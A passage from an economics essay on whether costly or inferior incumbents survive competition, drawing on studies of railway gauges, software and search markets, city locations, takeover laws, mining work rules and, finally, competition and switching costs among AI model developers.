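The standard railway gauge is a closer example of an inferior standard that survived. The gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, now used on over half of the world's railways, comes from a tramway for horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. George Stephenson had worked there and used the same gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for others. The team competing with his for the contract had proposed a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches.

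Puffert reports that many engineers today would choose a broader gauge if they could start again, but don't think the gain in operating efficiency would repay the cost of conversion. Their judgement implies only that the standard gauge's disadvantage is no greater than the cost of rebuilding the track and trains.

Having several railway gauges caused much more inefficiency than having a slightly narrow one. North America had six in widespread use by the 1870s. Where two gauges met, railways had to move freight to other wagons or change the wheels. Most railways in the southern United States used a five-foot gauge, which cut them off from the standard-gauge lines to the north.

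The southern companies solved this together. On 31 May and 1 June 1886, after months of planning, their crews moved one rail three inches inward on more than 11,000 miles of track. The new gauge of 4 feet 9 inches was close enough to the standard gauge for the same trains to use both. They were able to replace their half-century-old gauge in two days because fairly few companies controlled the track and could agree on a date.

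When the South converted its railways, it may have given up a slightly better gauge to join a larger network, since engineers have usually preferred broader gauges. The conversion was cheap compared with later proposals. Puffert cites an estimate of $5 billion for converting Spain's railways. Spain has kept its own gauge, even though the difference became more costly as its trade with the rest of Europe grew.

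British coal wagons show how divided ownership can discourage modernisation. Peter Scott thought the wagons had added greatly to the railways' operating costs. Collieries and other firms owned many of them, while the railways paid to haul them. Regulations required the railways to carry even antiquated wagons at set rates or pay their owners substantial compensation. The railways would also have saved little until they had replaced a large proportion of the wagons. Scott estimated that modernisation would have returned about 24 percent to society, but too little to the railways to be profitable for them.

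Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons because they let customers take small deliveries of coal and avoid expensive road haulage. Scott replied that few customers benefited from this. If he is right, a cost disadvantage of more than half survived for decades, far larger than anyone has plausibly claimed for QWERTY. But both the law and the difficulty of replacing the wagons together protected them. The wagons disappeared soon after the government nationalised the railways and the collieries, following the Second World War.

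### Light-water reactors

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this design won because of its early lead. According to Puffert's summary of the argument, engineers adapted the design from submarine power plants, and the United States rushed it into civilian use during the Cold War, when demonstrating a peaceful use of nuclear technology mattered more than finding the most efficient reactor. Experience with the design then made it the sensible choice for later stations.

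The history fits Arthur's model well, with a military programme supplying the head start. Whether the surviving design was worse is much less certain. Cowan claims that other designs might have been superior if they had received as much development, but nobody can observe that, and the claim includes no figure for the lost efficiency.

Some countries did develop alternatives to light-water reactors. Canada built its power stations around heavy-water reactors, which have supplied electricity for decades. Britain had less success with gas-cooled reactors. It ordered Dungeness B in 1965, and the station first generated electricity in 1983. France started with gas-cooled reactors and changed to light water at the end of the 1960s. Supporters of light water can cite the British and French experience as evidence that the alternatives were worse. Cowan's supporters can answer that these designs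 never had enough orders for engineers to solve their problems. The British and French experience is consistent with both explanations, so it can't settle the dispute.

### How often does the better program win?

People usually choose case studies for their known outcomes. *Does Quality Win?* (Tellis, Yin and Niraj, 2009) instead followed 19 markets for personal-computer products and services, mostly from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s. Two raters converted reviews in computer magazines into quality scores out of 10, and the researchers compared these with market shares.

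The leading brand kept its position for only 3.8 years on average. Across all the markets, a smaller brand overtook a larger one 34 times. In 23 of these cases, the smaller brand had overtaken the larger one in quality that year or earlier. In another seven, it was already the better product, and in the remaining four, quality did not explain the change.

| Challenger and leader | Challenger rated better | Challenger sells more |
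|---|---|---|
| WordPerfect and WordStar | 1985 | 1989 |
| Quicken and Managing Your Money | 1988 | 1990 |
| Excel and Lotus | 1989 | 1993 |
| Word and WordPerfect | 1991 | 1993 |

Users typically replaced or upgraded their software about every three years. When quality changed, personal finance programs and web browsers, whose users rarely needed to exchange files, had new market leaders within one replacement cycle. Word processors, spreadsheets and desktop publishing programs usually took about four years. Tellis and colleagues conclude that network effects delay better products but don't stop them. They add that network effects can even help a better product, because people who know little about quality copy colleagues who know more.

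Some of the matches between quality and market share could be coincidences. The quality ranking of two brands changed 37 times, or about once every five years in each market, so a change in sales would often have followed a change in quality by chance. A statistical model of the timing gives stronger evidence. The odds that a brand would overtake its rival were about four times higher one year after it became the better product, and more than three times higher after two years. Past quality also helped predict market share, but not the reverse, which makes it less likely that reviewers were simply praising whatever sold well.

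In another 18 cases, the quality ranking changed but the sales ranking did not. In eight of these, the brand that became better was already the larger one. In six, the better brand was small or its advantage was brief, and in four, the data may have ended too early to show a change. A better product therefore had a good chance of winning, especially if it stayed better for several years, but it could still fail.

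Ratchford (2009) points out in *Quality May Not Win* that the data include only products that companies decided to sell. If managers thought an incumbent's network was too strong, they might never have developed a better rival. Suppose better products are possible in 100 markets, companies launch them in the 40 where they expect to succeed, and 35 win. A study of launched products would find a success rate of 88 percent, although a better product had won in only 35 of the 100 markets.

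Tellis and colleagues also leave out the contest where network effects were probably strongest, the PC against the Macintosh, because they treat software for the two computers as separate markets. They count the move from DOS to Windows as a change of leader, though Microsoft owned both and Windows could run DOS programs. Ratchford notes that DOS and Windows had dominated for more than 25 years without being demonstrably superior to the alternatives. A change of product can therefore look like strong competition even when the incumbent firm never loses its position.

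The greatest weakness of Tellis and colleagues' study for judging a costly incumbent is its price data. These were reasonably good for only nine of the 19 markets, and in those nine a higher relative price went with a higher market share. Tellis and colleagues attribute this to how they had to combine the data. Their results are therefore more informative about a value overhead that makes a product slower or less capable than about one that makes it more expensive.

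### Sixty contests in a laboratory

An experimenter can decide in advance which product is better, a question people can always dispute in a market. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan did this in an experiment that Halaburda and colleagues cite, where participants chose repeatedly between two platforms, one of which was worse by design. Hossain and Morgan report, in a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), that participants never got stuck on the inferior platform in sixty contests, even when it had a head start.

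Zero failures in sixty contests is impressive, but if the contests were independent, it is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 5 percent. The result also depended on details of the design. Heggedal and Helland (2012) first replicated it, and participants moved almost perfectly to the better platform even though the inferior one began with a monopoly. The researchers then raised some of the payoffs for when participants failed to coordinate. Participants no longer moved reliably to the better platform, even though the change did not affect which platform was best for everyone, which was the safer choice, or how much a participant could be sure of earning.

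This sensitivity makes it hard to apply the original result to real markets, where some people lose more than others by using a different product from everyone else. Laboratory participants can try again within minutes, while a company that moves its staff to the wrong software may need years to recover. The experiments are good evidence that a head start does not have to trap people, but they can't show how often it does.

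### Why people stay with Google

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, studied an incumbent outside the laboratory. They recruited 2,354 people who used desktop computers and installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. At the start, 96 percent did most of their searching on Google. The researchers then assigned people at random to a control group or to one of three treatments, which give these results for Google users:

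| Treatment | What Google users did |
|---|---|
| Choose a default search engine, with help to set it | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Receive $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then choose | 58% switched, and 33% of those kept Bing |
| Receive $10 to make Bing the default for two days | 81% accepted, and Bing's share among them was still 46% after two months |

The first treatment made switching almost effortless, but hardly anyone switched. The second did the same and also gave people experience with Bing. About 19 percent of the Google users in that group chose Bing, which suggests that many had underestimated it. Nobody reminded the third group to switch back. Of those still using Bing at the end, 38 percent said they preferred it, and 42 percent said they had forgotten to change or were too lazy.

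Most people preferred Google even after trying Bing, so Google is not an inferior product that survived. In the researchers' model, the typical user of Google's Chrome browser would have to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and still $2.99 after getting used to it. If users were attentive, knew the quality of both products and had no switching costs, Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 percent. Inertia and unfamiliarity with Bing therefore account for part of Google's share, but Google would keep about three-quarters of the market without them.

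Another simulation better illustrates how an incumbent could survive with a worse product. If every browser started with Bing as the default, Bing's share would rise by 39 percentage points, to about half the market. Users would lose the equivalent of $73 each per year, because many would stay with Bing despite strongly preferring Google. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34 percent of users are persistently inattentive, so they don't change the default even when they would gain a lot by switching. An incumbent that controls the default could probably make these users bear a substantial overhead.

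The experiment also tested a deliberate loss of quality. For some of the people paid $10 to use Bing, the browser extension reversed the order of the search results. They noticed the results were worse, but the estimated fall in Bing's share, 3.4 percentage points, was too small to distinguish from chance. The true effect could be as large as 9 points, and more people might leave if the poor results lasted longer than a couple of weeks.

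Increasing returns from data seemed small in web search. Search engines learn from what people click on, so a larger one should give better results. Using Bing's records, the researchers estimated that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing's results that people click from 23.5 to 24.8 percent, though they consider this estimate more speculative than their others. The study covers only desktop searches, and its participants were richer and better educated than American adults overall.

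### Cities that outlived their advantages

Products rarely last long enough to show whether an early lead can survive for centuries, but towns do. People and firms gain from being near others, so a town can remain attractive because it is already large. But a good harbour may explain both why a town began and why it is still there. To test whether size helps a town survive, researchers therefore need places that lost their original advantage.

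*Portage and Path Dependence* (Bleakley and Lin, 2012) studies trading towns at the rapids of American rivers. Boats coming upstream from the Atlantic had to stop at the fall line, where rivers drop from higher ground to the coastal plain. People carried goods around the rapids, a practice called portage, and towns such as Richmond, Virginia, grew up there. Canals and railways made portage unnecessary in the nineteenth century. In 1880 the average fall-line county still had 13.1 percent of the water-transport jobs along its river, but by 1930 it had 2.6 percent.

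To separate persistence from a continuing advantage, Bleakley and Lin compare the places where a river crosses the fall line with other places along the same river and along the fall line. All the places on a river have water, and the land changes only gradually at the fall line, but only the crossings had portage. In 2000, counties near a crossing were about two and a half times as densely populated as the comparison implies they would otherwise have been.

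A further test uses the area of land upstream of each crossing, which indicates how much trade once passed through it. Where this area was 10 percent larger, modern population density was about 4 percent higher. At the crossing with the smallest upstream area, the estimated effect of portage almost disappeared. Better soil or weather at the crossings alone would not easily explain this pattern.

The towns' density relative to other places was about 58 percent higher in 1950–2000, after portage had ended, than in 1790–1870. Old buildings do not seem to explain this, because portage sites had a smaller proportion of surviving old housing than other places. Bleakley and Lin think later settlers and firms used the early towns to predict where others would go, although they can't rule out some other long-lasting investment.

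None of this makes Richmond a bad place for a city. Portage sites lost an advantage without necessarily gaining a disadvantage, so they are like an incumbent with no overhead. In *Resetting the Urban Network*, Michaels and Rauch (2014) look for towns in places that had become worse than the alternatives.

The Roman Empire built similar towns in Britain and France, and linked them by road. In Britain, urban life collapsed after the last legions left around 410, and the towns did not function between about 450 and 600. Many French towns survived. During the Middle Ages the roads deteriorated and water transport improved, so sites on the coast, or on a navigable river that led to it, became more valuable. If geography alone determined where towns stood, towns in both countries should have shifted towards those sites in the same way.

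From about 700 to 1700, French towns were roughly three times as likely as British towns to stay near Roman sites, on a measure that compares the odds of finding a town near a Roman site with the odds elsewhere. Today, 16 of France's 20 largest cities stand near Roman towns, compared with three of Britain's 20 largest. Medieval towns in Britain were about two and a half times as likely to have coastal access as Roman towns there had been, while coastal access hardly changed in France.

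Michaels and Rauch check whether British towns had always moved more easily than French ones. They find similar persistence in Britain and France from the Iron Age to the Roman period, and again from the Middle Ages to the Industrial Revolution. Differences in coastline don't explain the result, because the researchers compare changes within each country and allow for the share of land with coastal access. Many French towns also had better sites within 25 kilometres.

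Towns with coastal access in 1200 grew almost 10 percent faster per century until 1800 than towns without it. That is only about a tenth of a percent a year, but over six centuries it would make a town roughly 70 percent larger. Michaels and Rauch calculate that if every French town with at least 5,000 people in 1200 had had coastal access, their total population would have been 23 to 29 percent higher in 1800. If only the towns within 25 kilometres of a site with coastal access had moved there, the total would have been 10 to 12 percent higher.

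These figures may be too high, because some of the growth of coastal towns was probably growth that inland towns lost, and moving every town to the water would not repeat that gain. The French towns are still better evidence than QWERTY that a worse incumbent can survive for a very long time. The disadvantage was too small each year to give most residents enough reason to leave, but its total effect became large.

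Physical damage alone would not have freed the British towns from their old sites. Bleakley and Lin cite research by Donald Davis and David Weinstein showing that Japanese cities quickly returned to their earlier population trends after Allied bombing in the Second World War. Japan still had property rights, a government to organise rebuilding, and people who expected their neighbours to come back. Britain lost all three for more than a century after Roman rule collapsed.

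### When better rivals get through

The southern railways changed gauge because a few owners could act together, while coal users, collieries and railways each controlled only part of the British wagon system. Farmers face a similar problem with pest control. Puffert describes research by Cowan and Philip Gunby on farms that could replace some chemical pesticides with insects that eat the pests. Pesticides drifting from the next farm kill the helpful insects, so neighbours have to change together. The more neighbours there are, the harder it is to persuade them all. Resistance to pesticides or the arrival of a new pest has sometimes prompted farmers to switch.

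Compatibility can let users switch without first agreeing to do so together. Excel could read Lotus files, and Windows could run DOS programs, so users could move one at a time without losing their old work. Tellis and Ratchford both think this helped the newer products.

A new generation of products also helps rivals, because people who are about to replace something anyway have less to lose by switching brands. Software users were in this position every few years. Railways rarely are, because track and trains wear out at different times, and a town never replaces all its buildings at once. A costly incumbent should therefore last longest where it has many independent users, its rivals cannot make compatible products, and its equipment wears out at different times.

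These comparisons rest on few cases, and both sides have tended to choose cases that suit them. Economists who worry about lock-in study standards that lasted for a century, so they rarely see inferior standards that people quickly abandoned. Their critics prefer software of the 1980s and 1990s, when the market was growing fast, users upgraded often and new products could read old files. Both groups can therefore be right about their own examples but wrong about how often costly incumbents survive.

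Bleakley and Lin avoided much of this problem by including every place where a major river crosses the fall line, whether or not they had evidence of an early trading town there. A similar study of products would start with every rival that experts judged better or cheaper at a particular date, including those that no one manufactured, and count how many replaced the incumbent.

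## Does protecting a firm also protect its costs?

Microsoft kept its position when it moved its customers from DOS to Windows. A costly incumbent can likewise keep its customers while dropping an overhead. Competition can therefore eliminate a cost either by shifting customers to a leaner rival or by leading the incumbent to stop paying for the overhead. In the bakery example, the high-wage farms lose an order whether the bakery closes or its owner switches to cheaper flour.

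Increasing returns make a leaner rival less likely to displace the incumbent, but they may do nothing to stop the incumbent from cutting its own costs. In the example with 100 other users, dropping an overhead of $8 per user would raise the incumbent's profit from $15 to $23 per user. Its users would have no reason to leave, because the overhead gives them nothing they would miss.

### Who wants to keep the cost?

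An owner with full control can keep a cost for as long as she is willing to pay for it. A baker who owns her shop can spend her profits on expensive flour instead of a holiday. A founder who holds most of the votes in a large company can make a similar choice, and a protected market leaves her more profit to spend. But the cost then depends on the founder's control, which ends if she dies or sells too many shares.

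Managers of most large companies own little of the business. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, cite a sample of large American public companies in which 90 percent of chief executives owned less than 5 percent of the shares. A manager with 1 percent of the shares loses only one cent of each dollar the company wastes, so she may tolerate a cost that makes her job easier. The economist John Hicks suggested in 1935 that a quiet life is the greatest benefit of having a monopoly.

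In 1966 Harvey Leibenstein coined the term "X-efficiency" for a related idea, that firms seem more motivated to cut costs when they face more competition. Backus (2020), in *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, recounts George Stigler's objection, made ten years later. Stigler thought "motivation" was no substitute for economic reasoning, and it was hard to see why a monopolist would have less reason than anyone else to save a dollar.

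Stigler's objection is convincing about owners but less so about managers. Backus describes two later theories of why competition might affect managers. In one, competitors give owners a standard of comparison. If a firm's costs rise and its rivals' do not, its manager can't blame something they all face, such as the price of fuel. In the other, managers work harder because the firm might go bankrupt. A dominant network faces less of both kinds of pressure, since it has few comparable rivals and is in little danger of bankruptcy.

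Takeovers can restore some of the pressure to cut costs. Suppose the incumbent has a million users and earns $15 a year from each. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the company is worth $150 million. A buyer who dropped the overhead would earn $23 million a year, which would make the company worth $230 million, so the buyer could offer shareholders up to 53 percent more than their shares are worth now. The network makes the purchase safer because the buyer can expect the users to stay.

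Debt also limits what managers can spend. The network would let the company carry up to $23 of overhead per user without being displaced by rivals, but if interest payments take $12 per user, overhead above $11 would leave it unable to pay its lenders.

### When takeovers became harder

Between 1985 and 1991, thirty American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder to finance. Raiders often paid for a takeover by selling some of the target company's assets. The new laws blocked such sales for three to five years unless the board gave its approval before the raider built up a large stake.

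Each law covered companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two factories in New York, one belonging to a Delaware company and the other to a California company, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. The law would affect only the Delaware company's factory, while local economic conditions would affect both.

In the factories of protected companies, production workers' wages rose by about 1 percent and white-collar wages by about 4 percent. The companies closed fewer old factories and opened fewer new ones, so their size hardly changed. Productivity fell, which suggests that the higher wages did not pay for themselves through better work. Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that managers without much supervision prefer a quiet life to expanding their companies.

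These results support the view that sheltered managers let costs rise. The effects were modest, perhaps because the companies still had competitors, boards and lenders. The costs that rose were ones that made managers' lives easier, such as the cost of keeping good relations with staff. The same protection might not preserve an overhead that managers found inconvenient.

### The iron-ore mines

For nearly a century, high shipping costs kept foreign iron ore out of the steel mills around the Great Lakes. *What Determines Productivity?* (Schmitz 2005) studies what happened to the local mines when this protection failed. In the late 1970s, Brazilian ore delivered to Chicago would have cost over 20 percent more than ore from Minnesota. Steel production then slumped in Europe and North America, and the price of Brazilian ore fell. By the early 1980s, Brazilian ore would have cost over 20 percent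 less than Minnesota ore in Chicago.

Productivity in Minnesota's mines showed little trend during the 1970s. By 1987, the mines produced 2.2 times as much ore per hour of work as in 1980, and the Brazilian threat had receded. Schmitz used records from each mine to separate the sources of the gain. In every later year he compared with 1980, improvements within mines accounted for at least 73 percent of the gain, and the closure of less productive mines accounted for no more than 7 percent.

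Most of the improvement came from changes in work rules. Before the crisis, a machine operator could not replace a fuse or tighten a bolt, and had to wait for a repair worker. Repair workers had nearly 30 job classifications, so a welder might have to wait for a pipefitter. Meanwhile the machine stood idle and the furnaces kept burning fuel. After the rules changed at Minntac, the largest mine, repair work fell from over half of all hours to about 28 percent.

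Schmitz also checked other explanations. There was no major new technology, and the mines were investing less than ever relative to their output. Workers' skills had hardly changed either. In Canada, hours of work fell by 46 percent between 1981 and 1990, and adjusting for age and education only reduces that fall to 43 percent.

The mines therefore kept their market by cutting a cost, but they cut it because they were in danger of losing that market. Owners had mothballed a quarter of Minnesota's mines and were considering whether to close the rest for good. As long as the shipping costs protected the mines, they seem to have protected the work rules too.

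Robe River, an Australian mine, lost its work rules without facing any such danger. New owners replaced the senior managers and announced new practices on 31 July 1986. The union and the regional government resisted, but the owners won on most points within a few months. Labour productivity tripled, and production rose by about 75 percent over five years. Other Australian mines sold ore in the same conditions and kept their rules for many more years. This is only one mine, but it shows that a change of ownership can be enough to end a cost even when competition does not force the firm to cut it.

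The American mines may have waited for a crisis because workers were taking part of the profits as easier work. Schmitz doubts that this explains much, because idle machines wasted fuel and equipment without benefiting anyone. He suggests that the groups involved could not agree on how to divide the savings, or did not trust each other to keep an agreement. In *Mining Surplus*, Greenwood and Weiss (2013) later modeled the case formally, with companies and unions having divided the surplus before competition arrived. On either account, a sheltered firm may keep a wasteful cost for decades even though no one values the waste.

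### Replacing plants or improving them

Few industries face a threat as severe as the mines did, so Backus's study of ready-mix concrete is a useful comparison. Because concrete starts to harden in the truck, plants compete only with others nearby. Backus could compare about 300 separate American markets, using some 7,400 observations of plants from 1982, 1987 and 1992. He measured output in cubic yards, so a plant could not appear productive just because it charged high prices.

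A very productive plant may discourage rivals from opening nearby, which would make competition look less beneficial than it is. To avoid this problem, Backus used only differences in competition that he could trace to local demand, measured by building permits and spending on roads.

An increase of one standard deviation in competition, a fairly typical difference between markets, raised output from the same inputs by 3.98 percent:

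| Source of the gain | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Improvements inside plants | 3.39 points |
| Less productive plants closing | 0.34 points |
| Customers moving to more productive plants | 0.25 points |

The effect of closures was too small to distinguish from zero, although about a third of plants disappeared between one census and the next. Backus found that the best plants gained about as much from competition as the worst. They would have gained little if competition worked mainly by closing the worst plants.

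This breakdown depends on the assumption that plants' own decisions do not affect how their underlying productivity changes. Most of the evidence comes from comparing different places, and when Backus followed the same plants over time, his estimate was too imprecise to be informative. But his results agree with what Schmitz found in the mines, and with research by Dunne, Klimek and Schmitz on cement plants, which renegotiated their work rules after imports rose in the 1980s.

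The gain in concrete was far smaller than in iron ore, partly because nearly all these concrete markets already had several plants. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how much a monopolist could save.

Even when competition closes firms, it may not close the highest-cost ones first. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe quantities and prices separately, and found that efficient producers tended to charge lower prices. Earlier studies had measured productivity by revenue, which confused the effect of efficiency on survival with the effect of strong demand.

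Suppose one producer makes an item for $8 and sells it for $9, while another makes it for $10 and sells it for $12 because its customers are attached to it. The second producer looks more productive when measured by revenue per dollar of cost. If both prices fall by $1.50, the first producer loses 50 cents on each item and the second still makes 50 cents. Selection acts on profit, so customer attachment that raises the price can save the less efficient producer. But that producer's owner would still gain $2 an item by matching the other producer's costs, and the customers' attachment does not reduce that gain.

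### What the attachment protects

Whether increasing returns protect a particular cost depends on what users or suppliers would lose if the firm removed it. In the example with 100 other users, the answer depends on where the cost is:

| Where the overhead is | What a user loses if the firm removes it | Largest overhead protected |
|---|---|---|
| In the firm's internal work | Nothing | $0 |
| In a standard the firm can change for everyone at once | $3 of relearning | $3 |
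| In a shared standard that a small firm would have to abandon alone | $3 of relearning and $20 of network benefits | $23 |

The table assumes that the owner wants only profit, that each dollar users lose reduces what they would pay by a dollar, and that the change costs the firm nothing. A firm that had to spend $2 per user on new equipment would tolerate up to $2 more in each row. The second and third rows differ because a firm that controls the whole standard can move everyone at once. A cost in an open standard is therefore less likely to be removed than one in a proprietary standard, although an open standard has no sponsor to defend it from a rival.

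The QWERTY layout belongs in the third row, because a small typewriter maker would have had trouble finding buyers if it had been the only one to change the layout. Buyers weren't attached to the mechanism behind the keys, so manufacturers could replace the typebars and keep the layout.

A wasteful repair rule in the typewriter factory would belong in the first row, because the manufacturer could drop it without any typist having to relearn anything. An AI company could likewise remove an internal check that no user or outside program relied on.

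Suppliers can protect an internal cost that customers would never notice. When Inland Steel opened a new mine in Minnesota in the late 1970s, it accepted essentially the same union contract and taxes as the existing mines. Any newcomer mining the local ore had to deal with the same union and towns, so it could not escape these costs. Brazilian producers could, because they used different workers on a different continent. So a cost that every nearby rival bears is protected only until producers from elsewhere can reach the customers.

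A cost can also move from one row to another. If outside programmers write software that relies on a costly feature, removing the feature will break their programs, and the people who use those programs will lose something too. An adapter that lets the old programs run without it makes the feature replaceable again.

Some costs survive for a long time without protection from increasing returns. When railways replaced steam locomotives with diesels, the new engines ran on the existing gauge, and firemen no longer had coal to shovel. Schmitz notes that firemen stayed on American trains for decades because work rules required them. Passengers and connecting railways would have lost nothing if the firemen had left.

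## Do users of AI systems stay with the early leaders?

A company can keep paying for a costly value only while it keeps enough customers. The early leaders in language models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, face rivals that charge much less. Many of these rivals offer open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. A closed model is available only from its developer or the developer's partners.

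### Scale, capital and distribution

Training a model costs far more than copying it, so AI shares one source of increasing returns with Windows. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites estimates that the computing alone cost $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Developers usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Training a $170 million model adds $1.70 to the cost of every million tokens if the model handles 100 trillion tokens before it goes out of date, but only 17 cents if it handles 1,000 trillion. The busier developer could therefore spend up to $1.53 per million tokens on a value overhead before its costs exceeded the smaller developer's.

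This advantage doesn't work against a company that serves someone else's open model, because that company pays nothing for training. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models. The number of companies serving models there rose from 27 to 90 during 2025, and some open models had more than 20 suppliers.

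Followers may also train their own models more cheaply. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and by one estimate the computing for its base model cost only $5.6 million. That estimate excludes earlier research and experiments, and Taboga notes that later analyses questioned DeepSeek's figures, which were mostly self-reported.

Unlike the maker of Windows, an AI developer has to pay for computation every time a customer uses its product, and it can run out of capacity. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, paused new subscriptions within days of releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because it could not serve everyone who wanted it. A leader with more chips can accept customers whom an equally capable newcomer has to turn away. Overhead reduces this advantage, because a developer that uses a tenth more computation on each job can do about 9 percent fewer jobs with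 the same chips.

Chips require capital, and early leaders have raised a lot of it. Amazon alone has invested $8 billion in Anthropic. But investors also finance followers. Taboga cites reports that Moonshot was seeking a stock-market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion, roughly a hundred times its annual revenue.

Investors seem to worry most about developers with little to sell besides a model. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, around the release of Kimi K3, shares in the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell by 35 percent and 17 percent respectively. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have large businesses through which to sell them, fell by only about 1 percent. Other news also moved prices that week, so these figures don't isolate the effect of Kimi K3.

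A company that controls a phone, a browser or an office program can make its own assistant the default. In the Google experiment by Allcott and colleagues, many users who would have preferred another search engine stayed with the default because they were inattentive. The evidence for AI is weaker. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of OpenRouter's traffic, reports that people began using xAI's models for a wider range of purposes in late November 2025, when some consumer applications started to offer one of them free. The new users may have come because of the model's placement in those applications, because it was free, or both.

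### Learning that helps everyone and learning that helps one user

Developers can also use customer data to improve their products. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, distinguish across-user learning from within-user learning. In across-user learning, a firm pools data from different customers to improve the product for all of them. In within-user learning, it learns from one customer's repeated use to improve the product for that customer. Oxera's *Is knowledge power?* gives examples of both. Self-driving systems become more accurate as more people use and test them, while a Nest thermostat adapts to its own household.

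Across-user learning helps a leader win new customers, who get the improved product on their first day. Within-user learning, such as a thermostat adapting to one household, doesn't benefit new customers. But a household that changes brands has to train the new thermostat from the beginning, so this kind of learning acts like a switching cost that grows with use.

An AI assistant's stored memory is a clear example of within-user learning. Taboga observes that a user's conversation history, and the personalisation built on it, are hard to move between providers. This gives the user a reason to stay with a provider without making it more attractive to the user's friends.

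Hagiu and Wright's 2020 working paper contrasts learning from customer data, which raises what customers will pay for a product, with learning by doing, in which factory experience lowers the cost of making it. A product can also improve while people are still using it, so a buyer may care how many others will join later, much as in a network.

However, across-user learning often gives a weaker advantage than a network effect. Oxera's *Data-enabled learning* (2021) reports that in speech recognition, better AI and public datasets eventually removed most of the value of a firm's own customer data. By contrast, even a large network gains value from each new member.

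Suppose each doubling of a developer's usage data makes its assistant worth another $1 a month to every customer. A developer with ten times as much data as its rival could then have monthly costs about $3.30 per customer higher and still compete. If extra data stops helping at a level both developers have passed, the tenfold lead gives no protection. Allcott and colleagues estimated that Google's data would improve Bing's results only a little, so search may already be close to the level where more data stops helping.

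Rivals may also get some of the benefit without having the users, through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into Kimi K3.

Taboga gives a reason to doubt that copying works well for long tasks. A copy learns to do what the original does, but not how to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a 1 percent chance of going off course at each step, it has about a 10 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten steps and a 63 percent chance in a hundred. A leader's data may therefore be more valuable for agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, than for answering single questions. Taboga regards the lasting value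 of this data as an open question.

### When a customer has learned one model's habits

Companies that build products on a model also learn from using it. They write prompts that suit it, design tests around its typical mistakes, and connect it to their databases and programming tools. Some of this work is useless with another model.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of learning in two periods. In the first, a single developer sells access to its model to a company called the deployer, which adapts the model into an application. For each unit of use, the deployer earns θ and pays the developer a fee, w₁, out of it. The more effort the deployer puts into adaptation, the better the application and the more people use it. Effort and use are measured in units that make them equal, so Q₁ stands for both.

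The developer also chooses how open to be. Openness, η₁, stands for published weights, documentation and tools that make adaptation cheaper. The deployer's profit in the first period is

(θ − w₁)Q₁ − cQ₁² / (1 + η₁),

where c sets the general cost of adaptation. Profit is highest when

Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w₁) / 2c.

A lower fee or greater openness therefore leads to more use.

In the second period, a rival developer offers a model of its own. Staying with the first model is cheaper because of experience, which divides the cost of adaptation by 1 + kQ₁. The number k measures how much the deployer learns from each unit of use. Moving to the rival is also cheaper than starting from nothing, because the deployer can reuse what the first developer published. This divides the cost by 1 + η₁. In the case that Xu and colleagues study, the two developers end up with the same fee and the same openness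 in the second period, so the deployer stays if

kQ₁ ≥ η₁.

The deployer stays with the first model if its private experience with that model saves at least as much as the published material saves on the second.

One of their illustrations sets θ at 5 and c at 1, lets the developer choose a fee of 2.5 or 0.5, and limits openness to 1.5. The developer's most profitable choices are then:

| Strength of learning, k | First-period fee | Openness, η₁ | Value of experience, kQ₁ | What the deployer does |
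|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 0.31 | Leaves |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Stays |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | 1.29 | Stays |

When learning is weak, keeping the deployer would cost the developer more than it is worth, so the developer earns what it can and lets the deployer leave. At k = 0.20, the developer keeps the deployer by publishing less. At k = 0.25, it cuts its fee, and the extra use builds up enough experience to keep the deployer despite greater openness.

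Xu and colleagues do not include a value overhead, but a small extension of their model shows how large an overhead the developer could impose without losing the deployer. In both rows where the deployer stays, the developer has chosen the greatest openness that will keep the deployer, so any extra cost would make the deployer switch to the rival. At a k of 0.20 and a first-period fee of 2.5, a developer that published nothing reusable could impose an overhead of up to about 0.47 per unit of use in the second period, roughly a tenth of the 4.5 that the deployer keeps after paying the fee. A developer with costly values would therefore have a reason to be more secretive, which could conflict with those values if openness is one of them.

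Xu and colleagues find in an extension that the first developer has more trouble keeping the deployer if experience carries over to other models. They also assume that the competing models are about equally capable, so a clearly better newcomer could still win a customer whose experience with the first model would keep it from switching to an equally good one.

People also gain experience with cheaper models and build tools for them. By August 2026, outside developers had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's open Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The complementary products in a market may therefore now help an open rival more than the early leader.

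### A threshold for data feedback

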